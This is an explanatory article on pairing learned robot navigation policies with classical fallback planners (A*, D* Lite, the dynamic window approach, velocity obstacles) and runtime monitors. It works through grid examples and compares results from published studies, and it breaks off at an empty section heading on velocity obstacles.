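# A* search and velocity obstacles as fallback planners for learned robot navigation

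## Why a learned navigation policy is given a second planner

Robot navigation is the task of moving a robot to a goal without hitting anything. Engineers can write a classical planner, an algorithm that computes the motion from an explicit map or from the measured positions and velocities of nearby objects. Or they can train a neural network, a mathematical function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, to turn sensor readings into motion commands. Such a network is called a learned policy. It can often work with a single cheap camera, and it can learn behaviors that are hard to write down as rules, such as stopping for pedestrians. But nobody can list in advance the situations in which it will fail. Some designs therefore keep a classical planner as a fallback planner and add a monitor, which checks while the robot is running whether the network may keep control.

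A delivery robot in an office building might carry parcels down a corridor two metres wide and twenty metres long, from the lift to a door at the far end. It has a laser scanner that measures distances, a camera and two driven wheels. It needs a new command ten times a second to set its forward speed and turning rate.

### How training produces a policy

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built a rover similar to this robot and described it in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. It drove along a 20-metre laboratory corridor with two turns. Its steering network used two layers of 100 units to convert three laser distances (ahead, and 45 degrees to either side) into a speed and a turning rate. The network had roughly 10,700 adjustable numbers, which is tiny by current standards.

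The team set those numbers by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a program scores every action and adjusts the network towards higher totals. The trials ran in simulation, and the score at each step was

$$r = D - 1 + E,$$

where D is the distance gained towards the goal and the −1 discourages standing still. E is zero until the end of a run; it is then +300 for reaching the goal in time and −100 for a collision. Nothing in this formula forbids a collision. It puts a price on one: 100 points, plus whatever the rover would have earned afterwards.

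Imitation learning does not need a score. A person drives the robot while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's commands, and training adjusts the network until it reproduces those commands. Suomela, Takahata and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments*, used 4,565 hours of recordings from 161 locations in 35 countries, made by players who steered small sidewalk robots over the internet as a game. The network received a camera image and the distance and direction to the goal, and was trained to predict the player's commands for the next second. Policies trained on many locations learned to avoid obstacles without any explicit rule for doing so, but policies trained on a single location did not.

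### Why a good test score does not settle the matter

A policy trained by imitation can drift off course even in a familiar building. The human drivers kept to the middle of the corridor, so the recordings hold almost no examples from 20 centimetres off the wall. If a small steering error takes the robot there, the network has had little training for that position, and its next error is likely to be larger. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) gives the theoretical bound for plain imitation, in which the worst-case loss grows with the square of the task's length, so doubling the length quadruples the worst-case loss. The standard remedy, DAgger, comes from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). The half-trained policy drives, the expert supplies the right command for the states the robot reaches, and the policy is trained again on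 those examples. As *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains, this narrows the gap between the states in the demonstrations and the states that the policy itself brings about. DAgger corrects drift but does little for a building that neither the expert nor the robot has ever entered.

Suomela and colleagues tested how well learned policies handle new places, using real robots over 125 kilometres. Policies trained on 25 hours of recordings from one place tended to repeat the recorded route whatever goal they were given. One of them only drove straight ahead, and the team could not determine why. The policy trained on 153 locations did much better in four places it had never encountered, but people still had to intervene 0.86 times per 100 metres. Some of these interventions were due to cheap sensors and to commands being sent over the internet. Each doubling of the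 number of training locations cut failures by about 15%, and at that rate, halving the failures takes about twenty times as many locations.

Learned policies can generalise to unfamiliar surroundings, but not completely, and better training has not closed the gap. The policy in *Beyond Imitation* (2026) was trained on demonstrations and then improved by reinforcement learning. It was tested on 1,010 simulated tasks among densely packed cylinders and cubes, shapes quite unlike the furniture it had trained on. Reinforcement learning raised its success rate from 88.1% to 90.1%, which still left about a hundred failed tasks.

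Testing also has a statistical limit. If a policy completes a thousand test runs without a collision, we can be 95% confident that its collision rate is below about 0.3%, but only for scenes drawn in the same way as the test scenes. This bound applies to the average over those scenes, not to any particular scene. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma et al., 2022) points out that a model can fail on rare inputs even when the conditions of use match those of training exactly, because a finite training set contains few examples of rare cases.

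A high success rate does not rule out basic navigation failures. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) trained 780 small networks to steer a wheeled robot using seven laser distances, keeping only networks that reached their target in at least 96% of training runs. They then checked each network with a verification program, which searches all possible sensor readings, including those that never came up in testing. For 752 of the 780 networks, the program found a reading that made the network choose "forward" with an obstacle close ahead and free space to one side. When the team added a check for endless turning on the spot, only two networks passed every check. These figures count networks for which a bad input exists, and don't measure how often a robot would meet one. But the team did reproduce such failures on a physical robot, failures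 that the success rates had not revealed.

### The classical chain

A classical system splits the corridor problem into four jobs. Mapping records where the walls are. Localisation estimates the robot's position on that map, typically by matching the current laser scan to the recorded walls. A global planner finds a route across the map, often with A*, a search algorithm that finds a shortest path through a graph. A local planner picks the next velocity to follow the route and avoid new obstacles.

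The usual map is an occupancy grid, which divides the floor into cells and marks each one free, blocked or unknown. With cells five centimetres wide, the delivery robot's corridor takes 40 × 400 = 16,000 cells. When a laser beam returns from three metres away, the mapping program marks the cells along the beam free and the cell at its end blocked, while the cells behind that one stay unknown. Suomela and colleagues cite a 1989 article by Elfes for the occupancy grid.

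Nav2, the navigation software of the open-source robotics framework ROS 2, is an example of this chain, and *From the Desks of ROS Maintainers* (2023) surveys the many algorithms that can be used for each part. In the self-driving vehicle of *OpenPodcar2* (2026), Nav2 keeps two grids with a cost for each cell. The global grid comes from the stored map, and the local grid comes only from the live sensor. The planner computes a path on the global grid, and the controller uses the local grid to turn that path into timed motion. In the set-up described in *The Marathon 2* (2020), the paper that presented Nav2, the global planner runs once a second. If it finds no path, the software erases old obstacles from the map, in case the sensing was wrong, and tries again before trying more drastic recoveries.

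Each job produces a result that an engineer can inspect: a map, a position, a path or a velocity. This makes faults easier to find than in a network that goes directly from pixels to wheel speeds. Faults can still be common, and an error in one job affects the jobs after it. If localisation is off by half a metre, a path that is clear on the map can lead the robot into a wall.

### Three meanings of "untrusted"

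People who call a learned policy untrusted may mean that nobody has verified it, that the robot is in conditions the policy wasn't trained for, or that the policy's current command looks dangerous. A check designed for one of these problems can be useless for another.

An unverified network is unverified in every situation, whether the corridor is empty or crowded. Nesti and colleagues therefore treat every neural component as untrustworthy by definition. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) calls this the "zero-confidence" view and objects that it is much too conservative where a robot cannot do its job without learned perception. A proof before deployment would remove the distrust, but proofs can take a lot of computation. Amir and colleagues checked networks with just two hidden layers of 16 units, and 9.6% of the queries still ran past a twelve-hour limit.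 Without a proof, the network needs constant supervision by something that does not depend on it.

A robot may meet conditions that are only temporarily unfamiliar, such as plastic sheeting that decorators have hung along a corridor. A detector can look for these by comparing the current input with the training data. *InFeR* (Wang, Loo and Hsu, 2025) retrains navigation networks so that the internal summary of a familiar image stays close to a fixed bell curve. It then uses the distance from that curve as an alarm score, with a threshold set on held-out recordings. On a real robot, the detector caught all 20 blacked-out cameras in each of two networks, but only 18 of 20 obstacles that suddenly appeared at close range. It could also raise the alarm too early over chairs and tables. Sinha and colleagues note that the field has no agreed definition of what lies outside the training distribution,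 so it is not settled what such a detector should catch. A change in the robot's own behaviour can also create unfamiliar conditions. When Nesti and colleagues doubled the speed their network could command, the rover began to weave between the walls of an unchanged corridor, probably because it had never travelled that fast in training.

A dangerous command is a matter of one moment, and simple physics can test for it. A robot moving at speed v, which needs a time t to react and then brakes at a rate b, stops within

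$$s = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

The delivery robot, travelling at 1 m/s with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking at 1 m/s², needs 0.6 metres to stop. The monitor has to intervene if a command would leave less than this distance to the wall, even if the corridor is familiar and the network has a good record.

*Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) uses separate monitors for the last two checks. One measures how much room would be left if the robot began to brake now. The other scores, from 0 to 1, how far to trust the policy on the current information. The two can disagree. Trust can be low while the robot crawls safely down the middle of the unfamiliar sheeted corridor, and high while it drives at full speed toward a familiar bare wall. The braking check is only as good as the distances it receives. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, accordingly lists fresh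 state estimates with justified error bounds among the requirements for a safety check.

### Determinism is not safety

Classical planners have a reputation for being deterministic, verifiable and safe. These are separate properties, but they are often mentioned together. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), for example, describes the usual fallback as both deterministic and designed to respect the safety limits.

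A deterministic planner always gives the same output for the same input, which helps engineers reproduce faults. Determinism does not distinguish classical planners from learned ones, because a network with fixed weights is also deterministic unless its designers add randomness. All 780 networks in the study by Amir and colleagues were deterministic, and for 619 of them the verification program found a situation in which the robot turns left, then right, and is back where it started with the same sensor readings. Because the network is deterministic, the robot then repeats the same two turns forever.

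A classical planner can fail just as consistently as a learned policy. If a glass door blocks a corridor and the laser beam passes through it, the mapping program marks the cells in the doorway as free. A* then works as specified and returns the optimal route on that map, which goes straight through the glass on every run.

Verifiability means that someone can prove a statement about every run of the system. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved such statements for a broad class of classical local planners. They write that testing and simulation can reveal bugs but cannot show that there are none. A proof can show this for all behaviour that the mathematical model covers, but it cannot show whether the model is realistic, and the glass door is a case where the model is not.

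Safety, finally, depends on what one asks for. Mitsch and colleagues distinguish static safety, under which the robot never hits a stationary object, from passive safety, under which it is never moving when a collision happens. Passive safety is the more demanding. While the delivery robot reacts and brakes, a person walking towards it at up to V metres per second keeps coming, so on a straight line the gap must be at least

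$$v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2b} + V\left(t + \frac{v}{b}\right).$$

With V at 1.5 m/s, this comes to 2.25 metres, nearly four times the distance a wall requires. A robot can still satisfy the condition by stopping in front of a loaded trolley that has no room to brake. Passive friendly safety rules this out by also requiring the robot to leave others enough room to avoid it. The proof then needs further assumptions about how hard the others can brake and how fast they react.

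### Three parts and two questions

Every arrangement of this kind combines a learned policy, a fallback planner and a monitor. One example is the Simplex architecture, which pairs an unverified high-performance controller with a simple trusted one. Control theorists call the same structure a safety filter. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) explains why it can work. Suppose the robot starts in a recoverable state, meaning one from which the fallback can still keep it safe. The monitor passes a command from the network only if the next state is also recoverable. Otherwise the fallback acts, which by definition keeps the robot safe. Every state along the way is therefore recoverable, however bad the network is.

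The argument for a second planner depends partly on what the fallback can be relied on to do, which has to be established for each real system. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) observes that the safety guarantee holds for any fallback, provided the monitor correctly predicts whether the fallback will succeed. A weak fallback makes the filter intervene more often and confines the robot to a smaller set of states. A fallback that only brakes will keep the robot from hitting corridor walls, but it won't deliver parcels. One that replans with A* may deliver them if the map is right. A velocity obstacle is the set of robot velocities that lead to a collision if the other object keeps its present velocity, so a fallback based on velocity obstacles can deal with moving people as long as their velocity stays the same.

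The other question is what decides when the fallback steers, and by what rule. According to *Physical AI*, safe switching requires a justified set of states from which the robot can recover, enough lead time for delays in sensing and switching, and a rule for handing control back. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, warns that handover logic adds failure modes that papers on algorithms tend to neglect. Switching late can be enough to cause a failure. If the monitor acts 0.3 seconds late at 1 m/s, the delivery robot has already travelled 30 of the 60 centimetres it needed to stop.

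## How A* search with real-time obstacle avoidance works as a fallback

If the monitor takes control from the delivery robot's network halfway down the corridor, the fallback planner has to finish the delivery. A* finds a route from the robot's current position, and a local planner continually chooses velocities that follow the route while avoiding unmapped obstacles, such as a cleaning cart.

### Finding the cheapest route

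*A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, 1968) describes A* for any graph, meaning any set of nodes joined by links that each have a cost. On an occupancy grid, every free cell is a node. On a four-connected grid, the robot can move up, down, left or right from a cell, and each move costs 1.

For each cell n that the search has reached, the algorithm stores g(n), the cost of the cheapest route found so far from the start to n. It also computes h(n), an estimate of the cost from n to the goal, which is called the heuristic. Their sum,

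$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n),$$

estimates the cost of the cheapest complete route through n. Cells that the search has reached but not yet examined are on the open list. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Put the start on the open list.
2. Take the cell with the lowest f from the open list.
3. If this cell is the goal, stop, and read off the route by following the stored pointers back to the start.
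4. Otherwise close the cell and look at its free neighbours. Add any new neighbour to the open list, with a pointer back to the cell. If a neighbour already has a g and the new route to it is cheaper, lower its g and redirect its pointer. Go back to step 2.

A heuristic is admissible if it never exceeds the true remaining cost. For road maps, Hart and colleagues suggested the straight-line distance, since no road can be shorter. On a four-connected grid, the natural choice is the Manhattan distance, the number of columns plus the number of rows between a cell and the goal. It is admissible because walls can only lengthen the real route.

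With an admissible heuristic, the first route that A* returns is a lowest-cost one. To see why, suppose the search is about to stop at the goal with a route of cost 10, although the best route has cost 8. On the best route, the cell after the last one closed with its correct g is still open. It received its own correct g when the search examined the cell before it, and its h is not too high, so its f is at most 8. Step 2 always takes the open cell with the lowest f, so it would have taken this cell before the goal, whose f is 10.

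The argument depends on the algorithm stopping when it takes the goal from the open list, which can be later than when it first reaches the goal. In a small example by Hart and colleagues, the search first reaches a node by a direct link of cost 7, then finds a detour of cost 6. If that node were the goal, a program that stopped when it first reached it would return the worse route.

A heuristic is consistent if a single move never lowers the estimate by more than the move costs. In symbols, h(m) ≤ c(m,n) + h(n) for a move from m to n with cost c. The Manhattan distance passes, because each move changes it by exactly 1. Hart and colleagues proved that with a consistent heuristic the search already has the best route to a cell when it closes that cell, so it never has to reopen one. They also proved that no other algorithm with the same information and the same guarantee can expand fewer nodes,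 leaving aside how ties fall. (To expand a node is to carry out step 4 on it.)

The heuristic also affects how much work the search does. With h = 0 everywhere, the search spreads out evenly in all directions. If the heuristic sometimes overestimates, the search is often faster but can return a suboptimal route, which Hart and colleagues proposed as a deliberate trade-off. An engineer can also cause overestimates by accident, for example by giving diagonal moves a length of 1.41 but keeping the Manhattan distance, which counts them as 2. The heuristic is then no longer admissible, so A* is not guaranteed to find an optimal route.

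### A wall on a five-by-five grid

For example, a robot might have to cross a 5×5 grid, where (x, y) is the cell in column x from the left and row y from the bottom, both numbered from 0 to 4. The robot starts at (0,2), in the middle of the left edge, and the goal is (4,2), directly opposite. A wall fills (2,1), (2,2) and (2,3), leaving gaps only at the top and bottom of the middle column.

The Manhattan distance from start to goal is 4, so the first estimate of the total cost is 4. The table shows one order in which A* can take cells from the open list.

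| Cells taken | g | h | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,2), the start | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| (1,2) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| (1,1) and (1,3) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| (0,1) and (0,3) | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| (1,4) | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| (2,4) | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| (3,4) | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| (4,4) | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| (4,3) | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| (4,2), the goal | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The search first heads straight for the goal until the wall at (1,2) blocks it. It then expands the cells with an f of 6, none of which leads to a route of that length, before going around the top. The final route has a length of 8, twice the first estimate. The value of f never decreases along the way, as is true with any consistent heuristic.

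In this order, A* expands 11 cells before it selects the goal, compared with 21 when h = 0. The saving depends on how ties are broken, because 15 cells other than the goal have an f of exactly 8 and A* could expand all of them first. Such ties are common on a uniform grid with a symmetrical obstacle, although Hart and colleagues expected them to matter little because they would mostly occur near the end of a search. Programmers often break ties in favour of the cell with the larger g, as in the table.

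The route through the bottom gap also has a cost of 8. A* does not specify which of the two routes to choose, but the choice matters.

### Replanning when the map changes

The robot follows the upper route for three moves, through (1,2) and (1,3) to (1,4). There its scanner shows that (2,4), the next cell on the route, is blocked too. Before this scan, the planned route had 5 moves left. The only remaining route goes back down the left side and through the bottom gap, which takes 9 moves. The whole trip will take 12 moves, whereas going through the bottom gap from the start would have taken 8.

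Each of the two plans was optimal for the map at the time, but the trip as a whole was not, because the planner had assumed that an unobserved cell was free. Roboticists call this the freespace assumption. The opposite assumption, that unknown cells are blocked, would leave a robot in a new building with no route. Under the freespace assumption, the robot sets off, adds new obstacles to its map and plans again. Koenig and Likhachev (2005) argue in *Fast Replanning for Navigation in Unknown Terrain* that this process must end. The robot either follows its current plan to the goal or discovers that a link in the graph is impassable. It can make that discovery only once per link, so after finitely many discoveries it has either reached the goal or learned that no route exists. The argument assumes that links do not change status while the robot is driving.

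Replanning from scratch repeats much of the previous search. Koenig and Likhachev (2002) report in *D\* Lite* that repeated A* searches could take minutes on the large terrains then in use, while the robot stood idle. An earlier algorithm, D* (Dynamic A*), was 10 to 100 times faster because it repaired the previous search. Their own algorithm, D* Lite, finds the same routes as D* with a simpler program. According to *Fast Replanning*, a project page from Koenig's research group, the IDM Lab, variants of D* Lite's ideas ran on a Mars rover and on the car that won the DARPA Urban Challenge, a contest for driverless vehicles.

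D* Lite searches backwards from the goal towards the robot. Because the goal stays fixed, distances measured from it remain valid as the robot moves. In the five-by-five grid, blocking (2,4) changes the goal distance of only four of the 21 remaining free cells: (1,4) goes from 5 to 9, (0,4) from 6 to 10, (1,3) from 6 to 8 and (0,3) from 7 to 9. In a larger example by Koenig and Likhachev, about 15% of the distances change, and most of those changes don't affect the robot's new route.

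To find the affected cells, D* Lite keeps two numbers for each cell: its stored distance to the goal and a lookahead value, which is the smallest sum of a neighbour's stored distance and the length of the step to that neighbour. If the two are equal, the algorithm doesn't update the cell. When (2,4) turns out to be blocked, the lookahead value of (1,4) becomes 7, because its neighbours (0,4) and (1,3) both have a stored distance of 6. That 7 is wrong, since both of those distances assume a route through (1,4) itself. D* Lite therefore corrects a distance that has become too low in two stages. It first sets the stored distance to infinity, so that the distances that relied on it are invalidated in turn. It then rebuilds from cells that still have a valid route, in this case (1,2), which has a distance of 7 through the bottom gap.

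D* Lite takes cells from a priority queue ordered much like the open list of A*, and it stops the repair as soon as the robot's own cell is settled. If the program has already stored all distances, the repair here takes seven expansions, including one for the blocked cell, while a fresh A* search would need at least twelve. The repair never rebuilds (0,3) and (0,4), which are irrelevant to a robot at (1,4). D* Lite expands a cell at most twice per repair, once to discard its value and once to rebuild it.

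Replanning from scratch with A* sometimes works better than reusing earlier search results with D* Lite. *Pathfinding in stochastic environments* (Skrynnik et al., 2022) compared the two in preliminary tests where obstacles kept appearing and disappearing, and A* did better. Often a temporary obstacle had closed a narrow passage near the robot, so no route existed at that moment. A* searches from the robot and reaches such a blockage almost at once, while D* Lite searches from the goal and may cross most of the map before getting there.

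### An answer in time

A* is guaranteed to find a route only if one exists. If none exists and the map is finite, the search ends when the open list is empty. If the robot treats unseen space as free, its map may have no boundary, and the search can continue forever. Even on a finite map, a search may take longer than a moving robot can wait.

Skrynnik and colleagues therefore capped every search at 10,000 iterations. If a search hit the cap before reaching the goal, the robot took the first step along the route found to the examined cell closest to the goal. This greedy rule always produces a move, but it loses the guarantee of a complete search, so the robot may enter a dead end that a complete search would have avoided.

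To save time in another way, Tordesillas, Lopez and colleagues (2020) replaced A* with Jump Point Search, which skips runs of equivalent cells, in *FASTER*, a planner for fast drones. They report that it is ten times faster and returns equally short routes if the map weights every cell equally. A map that penalizes driving close to walls does not meet this condition.

Neither measure lets A* run in the delivery robot's loop that issues ten commands a second, but it does not need to run there. In the Nav2 set-up described earlier, the global planner runs once a second, and the local planner uses the last route it received until the next one arrives.

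### From a path to a safe velocity

A route on a grid is a list of cells without speeds or times, and it can turn through a right angle at a single point. A robot that drives at 1 m/s and can turn at most 1 radian per second needs a curve with a radius of at least one metre, or twenty cells of five centimetres. Unless the mapping program has widened every obstacle by the robot's radius, the route may also pass so close to a wall that the robot scrapes it. The route can also lead through obstacles that have appeared since the map A* searched was made.

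The standard local layer for this problem is the dynamic window approach, which Fox, Burgard and Thrun (1996) described in *Controlling Synchro-drive Robots with the Dynamic Window Approach to Collision Avoidance*. It searches over velocities instead of positions. Each candidate command is a pair (v, ω), a forward speed and a turning rate, and a robot that holds both constant drives along a circular arc. In every control cycle, the planner narrows the candidates in two steps and picks the best of those left.

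The obstacle avoidance planner first drops every pair of forward speed and turning rate that the motors cannot reach before the next command. If a delivery robot is moving at 0.8 m/s and can speed up or slow down by up to 1 m/s², its speed 0.1 seconds later can be anywhere between 0.7 and 0.9 m/s. This range and the corresponding range of turning rates make up the dynamic window.

Next the planner drops the pairs from which the robot could no longer stop in time. With dist(v, ω) for the distance along the arc to the nearest obstacle and b for the braking rate, a speed is admissible if

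$$v \le \sqrt{2 \cdot \mathrm{dist}(v,\omega) \cdot b}.$$

The software documentation page *Dynamic Window Approach* gives the condition in this form and cites Fox and colleagues for it. With a cart 0.4 metres ahead and braking at 1 m/s², the limit is 0.89 m/s. The formula leaves out the time before the brakes act. With the delivery robot's reaction time of 0.1 seconds, the stopping distance at 0.8 m/s is 0.08 + 0.32 = 0.40 metres, so the real limit is 0.8 m/s. If an engineer copies the formula without this correction, the robot could hit the cart at low speed. The monitor can also use the same stopping calculation to determine when to hand over control.

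Among the pairs that remain, the planner takes the one with the highest score

$$G(v,\omega) = \alpha \cdot \mathrm{heading} + \beta \cdot \mathrm{clearance} + \gamma \cdot \mathrm{velocity}.$$

Heading rewards motion towards the target, clearance rewards distance from obstacles, and velocity rewards speed. The designer chooses the weights α, β and γ. Suppose each term runs from 0 to 1, with clearance reaching 1 at two metres. Driving straight at the cart at 0.8 m/s might score 1.0 for heading, 0.2 for clearance and 0.8 for velocity, while an arc round it might score 0.8, 1.0 and 0.8. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, driving straight scores higher, at 0.90 to the arc's 0.82. With weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the arc scores higher, at 0.90 to 0.58. Dobrevski and Skočaj name two weaknesses of the method in *Dynamic Adaptive Dynamic Window Approach*. It depends heavily on these settings, and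 it makes no provision for moving obstacles.

With the first set of weights, the robot does not hit the cart. The admissibility test forces it to slow down as the gap closes, and it stops in front of the cart, still facing its target. Ögren and Leonard (2002), in *A Provably Convergent Dynamic Window Approach to Obstacle Avoidance*, note that this method is safe by construction, but that one can build examples in which the robot never reaches its goal. The five-by-five grid could be such an example, because a local planner at (1,2) with its target at (4,2) faces the middle of the wall, and every route around the wall begins by turning away from the target.

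The usual way to keep the local planner out of dead ends is to give it an intermediate point on the A* route as its target, for example (1,4), and later points as the robot advances. Each target then lies in a direction in which the robot can drive. On the way to each target, the local planner steers the robot around obstacles that A* did not know about.

The two layers can, and often should, treat unknown space differently. A* can reasonably treat the area round a blind corner as free, because a mistake only leads to a detour. In the local planner, the same mistake can cause a collision, so a cautious local planner requires the robot to be able to stop within space that its sensors have confirmed as free. Tordesillas and colleagues point out that the need to stop at the end limits the robot's speed from the beginning of the manoeuvre. If the delivery robot has only 0.4 metres of confirmed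 free floor ahead of it, it may not exceed 0.8 m/s, even in an empty building.

FASTER avoids much of this loss by computing two trajectories in every planning step. One continues into unknown space and lets the vehicle keep its speed. The other branches off from an early point of the first, stays within known free space and ends in a stop. The vehicle follows the first only as far as the branching point, and if the next planning step finds no solution, it takes the safe branch. The drone reached 7.8 m/s in unknown, cluttered surroundings, which the team reports as twice the speed of earlier methods, and a wheeled robot drove at its top speed of 2 m/s. This resembles a Simplex architecture inside a single planner, since the vehicle can use the fast trajectory only while a safe one is available.

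### What the pair guarantees, and what breaks it

Given enough time, A* finds an optimal route on a finite map or reports that no route exists. The dynamic window approach, when it accounts for reaction time, issues only commands that let the robot stop before hitting any obstacle it has measured. Both guarantees hold only if the map is correct, the robot's estimated position on the map is accurate, and obstacles stay still while the robot carries out a decision.

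A* needs a correct map. The glass door showed what happens when the map lacks an obstacle, but a map that still shows an obstacle no longer in the building can be just as disabling. Skrynnik and colleagues measured this effect on 64 × 64 grids made from video-game maps and city streets. The simulated robot saw an 11 × 11 patch of cells around it and had 512 steps to reach its goal. Square obstacles five to ten cells wide repeatedly appeared for 8 to 16 steps and vanished for as long. Without these obstacles, replanning with A* reached the goal every time. With 25 of them, its success rate fell to 38%, and with 200 it fell to 7%.

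Most of that loss occurred because the program marked every obstacle it saw as permanent, so the map soon showed walls where there were none. A modified version treated a cell as only temporarily blocked if it had been free before, and assumed the cell was free again once it was out of sight. This change raised the success rate with 25 obstacles from 38% to 88%, compared with 93% for a learned policy trained for the task. With 200 obstacles, the modified planner and the policy both succeeded 45% of the time.

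Forgetting can also cause a failure, which Skrynnik and colleagues illustrate with a door. The robot finds the door closed and takes a detour. After three steps the door opens, A* correctly finds that the way through it is shorter, and the robot turns round. By the time it arrives, the door has closed again. The robot makes no progress, even though each plan is optimal. Koenig and Likhachev's termination argument does not cover this case, because the link through the door keeps changing status. RePlan, an A* planner for fleets of robots on a grid, checks for such loops.

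The two layers depend on correct localisation to different degrees. The local planner works with distances measured from the robot itself, so an error in the robot's estimated position does not affect its measured distance to a wall that the laser detects. If the error shifts the A* route by half a metre and the route leads into that wall, the robot will stop in front of it undamaged, but the delivery will fail. The error becomes dangerous where the local planner relies on the stored map for obstacles that the sensor misses, such as a downward staircase drawn in by hand.

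Localisation errors also distort the map. If the estimated position shifts by up to 15 centimetres in either direction while the robot passes a doorway 80 centimetres wide, the program may draw each doorpost three cells too far in. The doorway on the map is then only 50 centimetres wide, and A* will find no path through it for a robot 60 centimetres wide.

The admissibility test assumes that an obstacle will not move until the robot has stopped. This is a stronger assumption than the common description, "static within one planning cycle", which ignores only 15 centimetres of movement if a person walks at 1.5 m/s and a cycle lasts a tenth of a second. When the robot is moving at 0.8 m/s, the test accepts a gap of 0.4 metres, but passive safety requires 1.75 metres if that person is walking towards the robot. *RUMOR* (2024), which presents a learned planner for settings with moving obstacles,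 attributes both collisions and poor trajectories to the method's disregard for motion.

Despite this, the approach has a good practical record. In Fox, Burgard and Thrun (1997), *The Dynamic Window Approach to Collision Avoidance*, the mobile robot RHINO drove safely around people at up to 95 centimetres per second. A planner that takes new measurements several times a second can correct many of its errors before they matter, and people step aside for a robot. A fallback planner cannot rely on either, because it takes over in situations that the monitor has flagged as unusual, perhaps when the gap is already too small.

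### Planning ahead among moving hazards

A* can also handle moving obstacles directly if the search includes time. Each node is then a place at a certain moment, so a cell may be blocked at one moment and free at the next. This requires knowing where every obstacle will be. *Real-Time Motion Planning with Dynamic Hazards* (Iceland, Tuisov and colleagues, 2026) tested in simulation how well this works and how it compares with a learned policy.

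The simulated vehicle crosses a field of 100 by 50 units that contains rotating "sprinklers", each sweeping a sector with a radius of 10 to 20 units. Touching a sector ends the run. The vehicle moves one unit per step, cannot slow down or stop, and can change its heading by up to 45 degrees at a time. It has 400 steps to reach the other side. In the deterministic setting, all sprinklers turn at a constant 10 degrees per second. In the stochastic setting, their speeds drift at random between 5 and 15 degrees per second. The team tested each setting with the whole field visible and with a view of only 20 units, and generated 1,000 scenarios for each of the four combinations.

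The learned policy was a network trained with proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning method, on scenarios of the same type as the test scenarios. In the deterministic setting, it was compared with two classical planners, A* with straight-line distance as its heuristic and greedy best-first search, which ranks nodes only by h and ignores the path cost so far. The times in the table are averages on a single processor core.

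| Deterministic setting | Success rate | Path length | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full view, A* | 100% | 114 | 38.6 s before the start |
| Full view, greedy search | 100% | 137 | 11.3 s before the start |
| Full view, learned policy | 85.3% | 135 | 0.0027 s at most per step |
| Limited view, A* | 96.4% | 117 | 5.7 s for the longest replan |
| Limited view, greedy search | 92.2% | 137 | 2.2 s for the longest replan |
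| Limited view, learned policy | 81.3% | 136 | 0.0027 s at most per step |

When the future is known, A* is much the better planner, and it performs only slightly worse with a limited view. The few failures with a limited view occur because the vehicle cannot wait, so it can enter a gap and then find the way out closed. The drawback of A* is that it can be slow. Most searches finished within tens of seconds, but a few hard scenarios took far longer, which the average does not reflect. At 1 m/s, the delivery robot would travel almost six metres during a 5.7-second replan.

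The long computing times come from the size of this particular search. On the ordinary grids used by Skrynnik and colleagues, A* took about one millisecond per step, while the learned policy took about nine on the same processor. A 64 × 64 grid has 4,096 cells. In the sprinkler field, rounding positions to whole units gives 5,000 positions, 24 headings and 400 moments, or 48 million combinations. The search examines only a fraction of these, but still a large number.

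Iceland and colleagues did not test A* in the stochastic setting because it would have needed a fixed prediction of how the sprinklers would turn, which they considered too fragile. They instead used another classical method, UCT (Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees), which simulates many possible futures before each decision and concentrates on the actions that have turned out well so far. With the whole field visible, UCT succeeded in 3.9% of runs with 2 milliseconds per decision, 52.1% with 100 milliseconds and 75.6% with one second. The learned policy succeeded in 76.3% with under 3 milliseconds per step.

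Iceland and colleagues conclude that the learned policy beats this baseline on success, path length and speed. The evidence is clear for path length and speed. The policy's paths averaged 152 units, against 199 for UCT with a full second, and its computing time was several hundred times shorter. Its lead in success rate was 0.7 percentage points, about as much as chance alone could produce in a thousand runs. The policy also had the advantage of training on the same family of scenarios, and the comparison leaves out that training time, which at the reported rate comes to roughly 100 hours for a stochastic setting.

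The paper concludes more broadly that uncertainty about how obstacles will move matters more than a limited view. The learned policy's results support this, since the same method fell from 85.3% to 76.3% when the sprinklers became unpredictable and lost at most four points when its view was limited. The classical figures support it less well. The team changed both the hazards and the algorithm between the two settings, so the drop from 100% to 75.6% does not measure how A* copes with uncertainty. Nobody tested A* there with a best guess of how the hazards would move and frequent replanning, which is how a robot would normally use it. The nearest evidence is the steep fall that Skrynnik and colleagues measured, but much of that fall happened because the map never cleared old obstacles.

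For a fallback planner, the most important difference between this simulation and the corridor is that the delivery robot has brakes, so it can stop and wait six seconds while A* finds a route through moving traffic. A* has to plan that route from the time the search will finish, because the obstacles will have moved by then.

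## How velocity obstacles work as a fallback

While the delivery robot stands still and waits for A* to find a route, a moving object can run into it. The dynamic window approach offers little protection because it treats every obstacle as stationary. A local planner based on velocity obstacles uses each object's measured velocity as well as its position. It takes the same place in the chain as the dynamic window approach. A* supplies the next target. The direction to that target and the normal driving speed give a preferred velocity, and the local planner looks for a safe velocity close to it.

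### From a collision cone to a velocity obstacle

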